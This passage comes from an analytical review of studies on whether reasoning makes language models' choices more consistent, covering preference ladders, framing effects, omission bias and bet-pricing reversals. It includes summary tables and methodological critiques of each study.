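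They turned this idea into "ladders" of seven statements. The fourth step of each ladder is a statement from *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, wrote three worse versions and three better ones, changing a single property such as quality or severity. Human reviewers revised some of the 146 ladders, then GPT-5.5 audited them all, and 100 were kept. To be kept, a ladder had to have an order that GPT-5.5 could recover exactly. The check that each step changed only the intended property was much looser. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it outright, while 115 were inconclusive and stayed eligible, so at least 91 of the final 100 had an inconclusive result.

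Ajayi and colleagues then had each model compare every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. Comparing one ladder with one outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step, and each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotone if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, the rates 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 meet this definition, but they would not if the fifth were 0.45.

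They also ran the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether the model picks the ladder statement significantly more often as the steps improve. They ran the tests on six models both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Monotone curves, reasoning off | Monotone curves, reasoning on | Curves with a rising trend, reasoning off | Curves with a rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
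| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are less incoherent when they reason, and that reasoning matters more than size, but the large gains are all in the GPT-5.4 family. In that family, Nano with reasoning on beats the much larger standard model with reasoning off, and Mini beats the standard model in both modes. Opus 4.6 and Nemotron gained 4.1 and 2.1 points, while GLM lost 8.8, so the average change across these three is slightly negative. Ajayi and colleagues say that other families are underrepresented and that the pattern may be specific to how GPT-5.4 was trained.

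The models divided into the same two groups on choices among steps of the same ladder. With reasoning on, all three GPT-5.4 models picked the better step more often (Nano went from 95.8% to 98.5%), while Opus 4.6, Nemotron and GLM picked it less often (Nemotron went from 97.7% to 94.2%).

### How much of the gain is coherence?

A model that always picks the ladder statement, or never does, has a flat curve and passes the monotonicity test because its win rate never falls. This is weak evidence of coherence, as is a fixed rule passing GARP, because the model may have given the generator's quality no weight. A flat curve can still be reasonable, since perhaps no improvement in a generator outweighs the survival of a species.

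The last two columns suggest that reasoning made more curves flat. Rising trends became less common in all six models, though Ajayi and colleagues mention the decline only for GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves never fell, but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% were monotonic without rising significantly. With reasoning off, the minimum is 12.5%. Flat curves could account for all of Opus 4.6's gain in monotonicity.

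This can't explain Nano's gain. With reasoning off, only 25.3% of its curves were monotone, so at most 25.3% could have been both monotone and significantly rising. With reasoning on, 58.2% were monotone and 76.8% were significantly rising. These shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the curves must have been both. Nano's choices therefore followed the order of the steps more closely with reasoning on. The published totals don't show whether the same is true of the other five models.

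A more decisive model is also more likely to pass the monotonicity test, even if it ignores the steps. If such a model flips a coin on every trial, only about 0.2% of its curves will pass, because random dips spoil the rest. If it always picks the outside statement, every curve passes. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which keeps choice noise well below the coin-flip case, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Even so, one changed answer in 20 can make a curve fail, because a drop from 1.00 to 0.95 counts as a failure. The model still makes the same choice nearly every time, so a failed curve doesn't necessarily contain a cycle.

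A second measure in the study is closer to the fitted utilities of Mazeika and colleagues. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a predictor of choices from the step and the outside statement, then tested it on held-out comparisons. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two choices. AUC was higher with reasoning on in all six language models, rising from 0.854 to 0.943 in Nano. But more decisive answers are easier to predict whatever they depend on, so a fairer measure is how far the AUC exceeds that of the same predictor fitted to shuffled steps. With reasoning on, this margin grew in four language models and shrank in Mini and Nemotron.

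A utility function can predict a model's choices fairly well even when those choices are often inconsistent. For the base version of GLM-4.5, which had only the initial training on text, the utility function reached an AUC of 0.794, and the steps helped predict the model's choices on 99 of the 100 ladders. However, only 10.1% of the model's curves were monotone.

The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the prompt changed when reasoning was switched on. With reasoning off, the prompt required only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, it included instructions to take time and reason through the question. Output limits with reasoning on also differed between models, at 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the other three. Ajayi and colleagues discarded answers they could not parse, so if the limit cut off some of the longer GPT-5.4 answers, the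 scores exclude those questions. The limit also means that the large gains came with very short reasoning, and variation between answers may grow as reasoning gets longer.

### Did reasoning reveal an existing order?

Ajayi and colleagues interpret their results as showing that reasoning brings out evaluative structure the model already has rather than creating it. If reasoning created coherence, they argue, it would help most where coherence was lowest, but it helped less for some kinds of value that started out less coherent. In the standard GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the share of monotone curves from 56% to 90% for statements about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. In Mini, the share rose from 58% to 86% for global politics and from 29% to 36% for personal freedom.

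The evidence for this pattern is weak. The final set has only one ladder about religion, compared with three about personal freedom and four about life and species. The religion ladder yields 30 curves per model, so a rise from 7% to 10% means that three curves passed instead of two.

Comparing models instead of values also gives the opposite result. Nano was the least coherent of the GPT-5.4 models without reasoning and gained the most from it. Ajayi and colleagues describe this as reasoning compensating for limited capacity. By their own rule, that would mean reasoning creates coherence. But the rule is doubtful, since coherence might be hardest to build where it is most lacking, such as on questions where the training text is full of disagreement.

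Choice noise is greatest in close calls, so a category with many close calls will have more of it. A model that is nearly indifferent about religious matters would look less coherent there even if it had a single ranking. This weakens their other argument, that noise cannot explain the incoherence because it would be spread evenly over the categories.

The comparisons within ladders support their interpretation better. Even with reasoning off, Nano picked the better of two steps 95.8% of the time. It could already tell which version was better, but often failed to apply that order consistently when comparing the steps with outside statements. Reasoning may have helped it do so, and in that sense revealed an order that Nano already had. But comparing a debt with the loss of a species also requires a way to weigh one against the other, and the results don't show whether Nano's direct answers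 reflected a stable one.

Monotonicity scores cannot show whether reasoning removes noise from an existing ranking or produces a new one, because they record the shape of a curve and not which statements win. A researcher could average a model's direct answers over many wordings and both orders of each pair, derive a ranking of all the statements, and check whether the choices made with reasoning on follow it. Reasoning has mostly removed noise if they do, but it has produced a new ranking if many choices flip and settle into a different, equally orderly one.

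### If the model has several rankings

Both possibilities assume that there is one ranking to find, and the evidence from Chawla and colleagues counts against that. Their test covers the whole family of models that includes Thurstone and Bradley–Terry. They ordered the items by average win rate and used the data to estimate how the chance of winning depends on the gap between two items, so the test doesn't rely on a particular formula for the noise. If they are right, a single fitted utility function averages over preferences that differ in kind.

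They then fitted a mixture of rankings, which often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. Their measure of the effective number of rankings equals 1 when one ranking has all the weight. On the runaway-car dilemmas, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.86 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 14B are reasoning models, but the three models also differ in many other ways, so these figures do not show that reasoning increases the effective number of rankings.

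OLMo 3 7B needed 4.86 rankings for the populations of American cities. Because that question has one correct order, the rankings are more likely to be different ways of guessing than rival systems of value. We should therefore be cautious about treating the rankings in other tasks as rival systems of value, as Chawla and colleagues' phrase "parliament of thoughts" suggests. Tests on artificial data also showed that the method becomes less reliable once there are five rankings, so the highest counts are the least certain.

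The same idea might apply to reasoning, with each trace following one ranking but different traces following different rankings. Chawla and colleagues do not test this, but its effects can be calculated for the earlier example, where the traces split equally among three rankings and the majority preferences form a cycle. If every trace follows its ranking perfectly and the model writes a new trace for each pair, each majority preference wins two times in three, and a single round of questions produces a cycle 33% of the time. If each answer agrees with its ranking only 80% of the time, those win rates fall to 60% and the cycle rate falls to 28%. Reasoning that made answers follow their rankings more reliably would therefore produce more cycles, even if the rankings stayed the same. This could partly explain the results for the judges in the two earlier studies.

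Reasoning would remove the cycle if it led the model to one of the three rankings in more than half the traces, because the majority preferences would then follow that ranking. A prompt that names a standard might do this, and so might training the model to raise the same considerations every time.

Chawla and colleagues' mixture model could help separate these effects because it has separate parameters for how often the language model answers at random, how sharply it distinguishes the items, and how much weight each ranking carries. A researcher could fit the mixture model to the same language model's choices with reasoning off and on and see which parameters change. A simpler experiment would be to ask about all three pairs within one chain of thought. If each trace follows a single ranking, those answers should be transitive even when answers from separate traces form cycles. If cycles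 also appeared within single traces, the language model would have to be changing its standard partway through its reasoning.

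## Does reasoning protect choices from the way options are worded?

Reasoning seems to protect a model's choices from the way options are worded mainly when the model can calculate the answer. The evidence for protection is much weaker for questions of judgment.

Suppose a customer can sue a shop for $5,000, and the case would cost her $2,000. Her lawyer can tell her that she has a 60% chance of recovering the money, or that she has a 40% chance of not recovering it. Under both wordings, she has a 60% chance of ending up $3,000 ahead and a 40% chance of ending up $2,000 behind, for an average gain of $1,000. She might pursue the case or drop it depending on how cautious she is, but the change in wording gives her no reason to choose differently.

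Language models often change their advice when the same probability is worded as a loss instead of a gain. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 decisions about health, finance, careers and legal rights, and stated each one at four probabilities of success. Seven models could recommend yes, no or uncertain. Their recommendations differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between yes and no were rare (0.6%). The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

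The reasoning models were not reliably more consistent than the conversational models. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, both conversational models. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Reasoning models choosing between gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* suggests the opposite. In the study, 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles, such as 5,000 with probability 0.8 or 3,500 for certain. The study compared their answers with those of a chooser that always takes the higher average payoff, which here is the gamble (4,000 against 3,500).

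Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with the payoff maximizer's. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people, though the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the highest average payoff. The reasoning models were also largely insensitive to the order of the gambles, to whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and, with the exceptions already mentioned, to whether the prompt asked for an explanation. The conversational models were sensitive to all three.

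The gain-loss part of this result says less about wording than it first appears to. In the loss version, the model chooses between losing 5,000 with probability 0.8 and losing 3,500 for certain. That is a different pair of options, whereas the lawyer's two sentences describe the same one. The study's measure of frame consistency is

1 − average of |P(gamble, gains) − (1 − P(gamble, losses))|,

so a chooser scores 1 if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. Applied to four imaginary choosers, the formula gives these scores:

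| Chooser | Takes the gamble, gains | Takes the gamble, losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Plays safe with gains, gambles to escape losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always plays safe | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Takes the higher average payoff with gains, flips a coin with losses | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The chooser in the second row follows the pattern described by prospect theory, made famous by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and gets a perfect score. This may be why people scored as more consistent than the conversational models, a result the researchers call surprising. A model that always chooses the safe option scores 0, even though its policy is perfectly stable. A low score can therefore come from caution or from random variation in choices.

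Noise probably matters a good deal. The researchers also fitted a model of choice with a decisiveness parameter for gains and another for losses. A value near 0 means coin flipping, and the fitting procedure capped both at 1,000. The open models allow comparisons within a family:

| Model | Training for mathematical reasoning | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 57 | 0.01 |
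| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | No | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Yes | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | No | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Like the chooser in the last row of the earlier table, the two Qwen conversational models are reasonably decisive about gains and close to random about losses. The exact values are uncertain (the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loss parameter extends to 16), but every model with mathematical training was more decisive than its conversational counterpart. The researchers conclude that this training is a key difference between the two groups.

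They may be right, but this would be a finding about training. Like other comparisons between models, it doesn't isolate the effect of the chain of thought. To do that, a researcher would need Qwen3-30B-Thinking's answers with reasoning turned off.

The Olmo models offer weak evidence that the training isn't sufficient by itself. Their developers started the conversational 7B model from an early version of the thinking model. That early version already chose almost like a payoff maximizer, with decisiveness of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. After the first round of conversational training, these values fell to 309 and 130. We can't tell from this comparison whether the new training undid some of the old or the model chose less decisively because it no longer reasoned at length.

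### Turning reasoning on in the same model

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, comes closer to isolating reasoning. The experiment used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases known from human psychology:

- Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate.
- Framing is the effect of describing an outcome as a gain or a loss.
- Loss aversion is giving losses more weight than equal gains.
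- Escalation of commitment is persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it.
- Availability is judging by what comes easily to mind.
- Confirmation bias is favouring evidence for what one already believes.

Each scenario has a control version and a version that contains the manipulation, and the model answers both on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan sampled every version ten times from seven models, with several reasoning budgets for the reasoning models, for 12,350 calls in total. The bias score is

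s = k × (mean answer with the manipulation − mean answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1),

where k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If a manager in the story mentions an irrelevant high number and the model's average answer moves from 5 to 7 on an 11-option scale, the score is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. A score of 0 means that the manipulation had no effect on the average answer. The size of the score without its sign, |s|, measures how far the answer moved in either direction.

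Reasoning did not reduce |s| in any of the four model families. Averaged over the families, |s| was 0.031 higher with reasoning (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .157). In three of the families, scores without reasoning were between 0.24 and 0.29, so even a reduction of 0.010, the largest in the interval, would be only about 4%. A large general benefit is therefore unlikely, at least on these scenarios. Reasoning could still reduce framing effects alone, because the results are averaged over six biases and an improvement in one may not show in the average.

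The DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons are between sibling models, so they have the same weakness as before, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were each compared with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. GPT-5.1's average |s| was 0.243 with reasoning off and 0.299 with it on, but the interval for the difference includes zero, as it does for Claude. GPT-5.1 is also one of the reasoning models that chose between gambles almost exactly like a payoff maximizer in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, yet irrelevant details in a story still affected its choices.

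Framing strongly affected the models' choices in these scenarios, but in the opposite direction from its effect on people. The average score was −0.336, or more than three steps on an 11-option scale, and all seven models had a negative average. Kraishan suggests that training may have pushed models past neutrality, which is possible but untested.

The sign of the measured bias deserves an independent check. Some scenarios reverse the answer scale in the manipulated version, and the scoring has to reverse it back. If one of those reversals were coded wrongly, a model that gave the equivalent of 8 out of 11 both times would appear to have moved by four steps, and more reasoning would not bring its score to zero. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but Malberg and colleagues, who built the scenarios, had found mostly human-like biases with them, and Kraishan cannot explain why the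 results differ.

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. Its score averaged +0.163 and ranged from +0.11 to +0.20 across the seven models. More reasoning did not reliably weaken it. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the score on all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average (p = .057), less than a tenth of the average anchoring score. Kraishan contrasts this with the failure of longer reasoning, but I would not read much into the contrast because the reduction is so small and there were only five scenarios.

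### The budget a user requests and the tokens a model uses

Kraishan also asked whether bias falls as reasoning gets longer. The reasoning models had limits of up to 8,192 tokens, and Kraishan recorded how many tokens each call used. The averages were as follows.

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
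| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

An eightfold increase in Claude's limit, from 1,024 to 8,192, raised its use by about 42%. GPT-5.1 used the same amount at every positive limit, because the service that passed on the requests converted the limit into an effort level, and all three limits produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the request set the limit to zero, and 79% of R1's calls exceeded the limit of 1,024. (Kraishan left the zero-limit answers of these two models out of the analysis.)

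GPT-5.1's reasoning did not get longer when the requested limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, so its nearly constant bias across that range doesn't show whether longer reasoning helps. Any study that varies a reasoning budget therefore needs to report the tokens used.

|s| did not reliably fall in any model as those tokens increased. In Claude, the only model whose limit affected its reasoning much, |s| changed by +0.003 per doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. In GPT-5.1, it rose slightly, by 0.008 per doubling (p = .018). GPT-5.1's average token counts ranged only from 0 to about 225, so this trend mostly repeats the comparison between reasoning off and on.

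These results cover a narrow range of reasoning lengths, since no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario and the limits barely changed how long R1 and Qwen3 reasoned. Five scenarios per bias are also too few to reliably detect a moderate effect on framing alone. Kraishan cites work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on other biases. That result is consistent with reasoning helping specifically against framing, though the comparison is again between different models.

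### Acting and letting things happen

A prompt can also keep the same two outcomes but change which one happens by default. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

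A model favours the same outcome in both versions only if it answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If it answers "no" both times, it lets the deer suffer in one version and die quickly in the other. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias. They use "action bias" for two "yes" answers, which also lead to opposite outcomes.

They tested eight models on 218 such pairs. The baseline prompt allowed only a yes or no, and four other prompts called for some kind of reasoning before the answer. The table shows results averaged over the models.

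| Prompt | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by more than half but more than doubled action bias, so consistency rose by only 8 points. Consistency improved in seven of the eight models but fell from 84.4% to 74.8% in Llama-3.1-70B, which had been the most consistent when answering directly.

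Arguing for the opposite, a standard remedy for human bias, reduced consistency in seven of the eight models. Gemma-3-12B dropped from 44.0% to 18.8%. Imagining the reversed default lowered consistency even more, although it directs the model to the comparison that would expose the contradiction. Lee and colleagues point out that both prompts require a tentative answer first. They suggest that a model leans toward inaction when it is unsure and then defends that answer. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, since the prompts differ in more than the early answer, but it shows that extra text before a final choice can make the choice less consistent.

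The prompt that asks for a principle led to lower average consistency than plain step-by-step reasoning, but this is due to Llama-3.1-8B, which answered "no" to both questions in 89.6% of pairs under that prompt. Without Llama-3.1-8B, average consistency is 76.4% for the principle prompt and 74.2% for step-by-step reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also examined how step-by-step reasoning affected 517 cases of omission bias. The answers became consistent in 270 cases, the bias remained in 174, and it turned into action bias in 73. The reasoning contained moral principles or similar language in 60.7% of the cases that became consistent, 61.6% of those that turned into action bias, and 44.8% of those that did not change. Such language was thus more common when the models moved away from inaction, but no more common when this made their answers consistent than when it produced action bias.

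Two features of the test limit what it can show about wording. First, Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a language model playing different moral philosophers had favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias was much rarer in the scenarios they discarded (about 12% with direct answers), so the rates describe unusually contested dilemmas. Second, the two versions differ in what the driver has to do. Someone who thinks causing a harm is worse than allowing one might answer "no" to both questions on principle, a defence that the lawyer's two sentences don't allow.

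### Does it help to turn words into numbers?

Much of this evidence could be reconciled by one explanation, which is that a reasoning model may convert a description into probabilities and payoffs, calculate the average payoff for each option, and choose the higher one. The original wording would then have little effect on the choice. This method would work well for the gambles in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, where one option always has the higher average payoff, but poorly for a choice about an injured deer.

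The same study offers some support. Its researchers also described the gambles indirectly, as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which makes the calculation longer. The leading reasoning models changed only moderately, but most of the open ones moved sharply away from the payoff maximizer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's decisiveness fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.82 for losses. Some of this kind of change can be legitimate, because a list of 20 payoffs is a random sample whose average may favour the other gamble.

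Conversational models generally chose more like the payoff maximizer when the prompt requested a one-sentence explanation than when it requested a mathematical one. But the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could choose first and do the mathematics afterwards, when it could no longer affect the choice.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, seems at first to confirm the explanation. Payne wrote stories about business, sport and international crises, each with three options worth 0.5 points on average: a certain 0.5, a 50% chance of 1, or a 25% chance of 2. Each story had a gain version and a loss version, and models often took more risk in one than in the other. Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, the same choice in mathematical notation with no story, and the difference disappeared. In all 200 trials, o3 answered that the options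 were equal, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne made them pick one, both always chose the certain 0.5.

The mathematical prompt, however, told the models how to value the options. It defined the value of a change as equal to its size and asked for the action with the highest average value. A model that can do the arithmetic has to find a three-way tie in both versions, whatever its own attitude to risk. The experiment shows that GPT-4o and o3 can solve the problem as stated. It doesn't show that they would have been indifferent if the prompt had removed the story and left the valuation open. (The same difficulty arose with Tak and colleagues' instruction to maximize money.)

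The stories are more informative, because o3 often did the calculation there too. Payne reports that it worked out the average payoffs correctly in about 85% of the military scenarios, yet it still took significantly more risk in the loss version of two of them. In two answers, o3 found the three options equal and used the story to choose between them. It chose to deploy forces for the sake of deterrence in one, which was about a territorial dispute, and to negotiate in the other.

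This suggests a narrower explanation, which is that calculation protects a choice from wording when it shows that one option is better. It always does so in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, even if the margin is as small as 33 against 32.64. Calculation never favors one option in Payne's stories, so the model has to choose on other grounds. The legal, medical and financial questions of Zhang and colleagues probably fall in between. A question may give a 60% chance of success, but the model still has to judge whether that is good enough.

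Payne also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode. Each option had a risk score of 0, 1 or 2, and the framing effect was the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version.

| Story | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 |
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 |
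| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 |

The average absolute effect is 0.57 in both columns. This is consistent with reasoning offering no protection when the options tie, but the test is weak. Payne asked for a rationale in every condition, and in the published examples the rationale comes before the decision, so Claude may have written a chain of thought even with thinking off. The gain and loss versions also differ in more than wording. In the championship story, with two minutes left, the team is level in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version, and a coach can reasonably take more risks when far behind.

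The clearest evidence that a neutral description helps comes from changing the prompt instead of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tried "probability canonicalization", which puts the probability into a standard form. With it, recommendations differed between the gain and loss versions in 6.68% of cases, down from 34.20%. A model could make the same conversion in its chain of thought, by noting that a 40% chance of failure is a 60% chance of success. The arithmetic is easy for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet both changed their advice in about a third of cases. Either they didn't make the conversion, or they made it and the original wording still influenced them.

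Reading the chains of thought would help distinguish these possibilities. A better experiment would compare one model with reasoning on and off, using pairs of wordings as closely matched as the lawyer's. In half the questions, one option would have a clearly higher average payoff, and in the other half the average payoffs would be equal. If calculation is what protects a choice, turning reasoning on should shrink the effect of wording in the first half and leave it mostly unchanged in the second.

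## Does reasoning help when the order of options or the way of asking changes?

Reasoning seems to help somewhat when the question changes from "which do you choose?" to "what is each worth?", but it may make small models more sensitive to the order of the options. The evidence on both points is thin and comes mainly from one unreviewed experiment on four large models and a robustness check on four small ones.

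Someone who prefers tea to coffee should order tea whichever drink the menu lists first, and should also value a cup of tea more highly than a cup of coffee. The second requirement, which people often violate, is called procedure invariance because the preference should not depend on the procedure that reveals it.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets such as these:

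- The safer bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95.
- The riskier bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In 42.5% of cases, a student chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal occurred in 3.1% of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

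Lichtenstein and Slovic's proposed explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds. The students priced the riskier bets at $3.56 more than their average payoff, and the safer bets at 7 cents less. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, since they can compare the odds directly. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) summarizes later work by Tversky and colleagues, which also found that payoffs count for more in pricing than in choosing.

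A trader can exploit these reversals, as in the mug example. If someone prices the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $4 but would rather have the safer one, the trader can sell them the riskier bet for $7, take it back in exchange for the safer one, and then buy the safer one back for $4, gaining $3.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether careless answers could explain the result. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p in both tasks, but sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. To fit the first experiment's data, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. Even at p = 0.5, which comes closest, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common.

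Careful thought did not remove the reversals either. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and gave each answer three times, with reminders of their earlier answers and encouragement to reconsider. Eleven of them still made the typical reversal at least some of the time. The pattern also appears outside gambling. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found that people tend to choose the sooner of two payments but put a higher value on the later one.

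### The same reversal in language models

A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum, describes an experiment that tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of a safer and a riskier bet. Each model was asked in separate queries which bet it preferred and at what price it would sell each one. The experiment used three prompt formats, each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, and ten samples of every question. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was clearly better, brought the total to 25,920 calls.

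Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer bet, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet gets the higher price, with a tie counting as half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its reversal rate is (0.80 × 0.65) + (0.20 × 0.35) = 0.52 + 0.07, or 59%. The first term is the typical human reversal, choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher, and the second is the opposite reversal.

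The results for the main prompt format, averaged over the four models, were as follows.

| Measure | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound on inconsistency | 34.2% | 27.1% |

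Total inconsistency fell in all four models, most in Anthropic's and least in OpenAI's, with DeepSeek's and Google's in between. Inconsistency was low when one bet was plainly better, so the models could compare bets when probability and payoff did not favor different ones.

The lower bound is needed because choice noise alone can produce a high inconsistency rate. A model that flips a coin for every choice and every price comparison has c = v = 0.5 and an inconsistency rate of 50%, although neither way of asking favours either bet. The bound is the absolute difference between c and v. In the earlier example, the model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, so at least 45% of its choices must conflict with its prices, however they are paired.

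Inconsistency above the bound fell from 14.2 to 3.6 points, which accounts for 10.6 points of the 17.7-point improvement. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from answers becoming more repeatable. The other 7.1 points reflect choices and prices moving closer together.

The bound still contains some noise, because with ten samples, c and v will differ by chance. If both were truly 50%, the bound would average roughly 16%. Subtracting the second row of the table from the first gives the average of c − v with its sign kept, so chance differences in opposite directions cancel out. By this measure, the tilt toward the human kind of reversal fell by about a third, from 29.4 to 20.1 points. The same figure for the students in 1971 is 39.4 points, though they faced different bets.

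Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from ties rather than contradictions. A model that calculates average payoffs correctly will give the same price to two bets with the same average. If it then always chooses the safer bet, the formula gives c = 1 and v = 0.5, so the model scores 50% on both the inconsistency rate and the lower bound, even though choosing either of two equally valuable bets is consistent. Some of the pairs had nearly equal averages, and the experiment treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied. Payne found that GPT-4o and o3 did this, calling three options equal and taking the certain one when they had to pick. Reasoning may therefore have helped more than the table shows, and counting the ties would show how much more.

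It's also unclear how much of the change is due to reasoning itself. A provider's reasoning setting can alter several things at once, and the lowest setting doesn't always turn reasoning off. Visible answers were also longer at the highest setting, averaging 452 tokens instead of 47. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini became more consistent without its visible answers getting longer.

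The experiment has some strengths for a forum post. Its author registered the design in advance and balanced the display order exactly, and only nine replies were unreadable. But it has not been peer reviewed, and the author describes the paper behind it as a work in progress. The opening example also mistakenly describes two sales leads as equal in expected value, when one is worth $240 on average and the other $280.

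The amount of inconsistency an experiment finds may depend on how the prompt asks for a price, including whether it asks for a buying or a selling price. Lichtenstein and Slovic found fewer of the typical reversals when people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. With a neutral prompt, every language model Tak and colleagues tested gave selling prices below its buying prices, as already described for Qwen3-4B. The selling prices were higher when the buyer wanted the object as a gift than when the seller wanted to get rid of it.

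### Position bias in four small models

The evidence on order is less favourable to reasoning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had models choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The study fitted this equation to their choices:

log-odds of choosing the first portfolio = α + κ[(μ₁ − μ₂) − β(R₁ − R₂)].

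Here μ is the expected return in percent, and R is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the expected return. The parameter β measures risk aversion, κ measures decisiveness, and α is the position bias. Because α is added to the log-odds, the model should choose the first of two equally valuable portfolios with probability 1/(1 + e^−α), which is 50% when there is no bias (α = 0).

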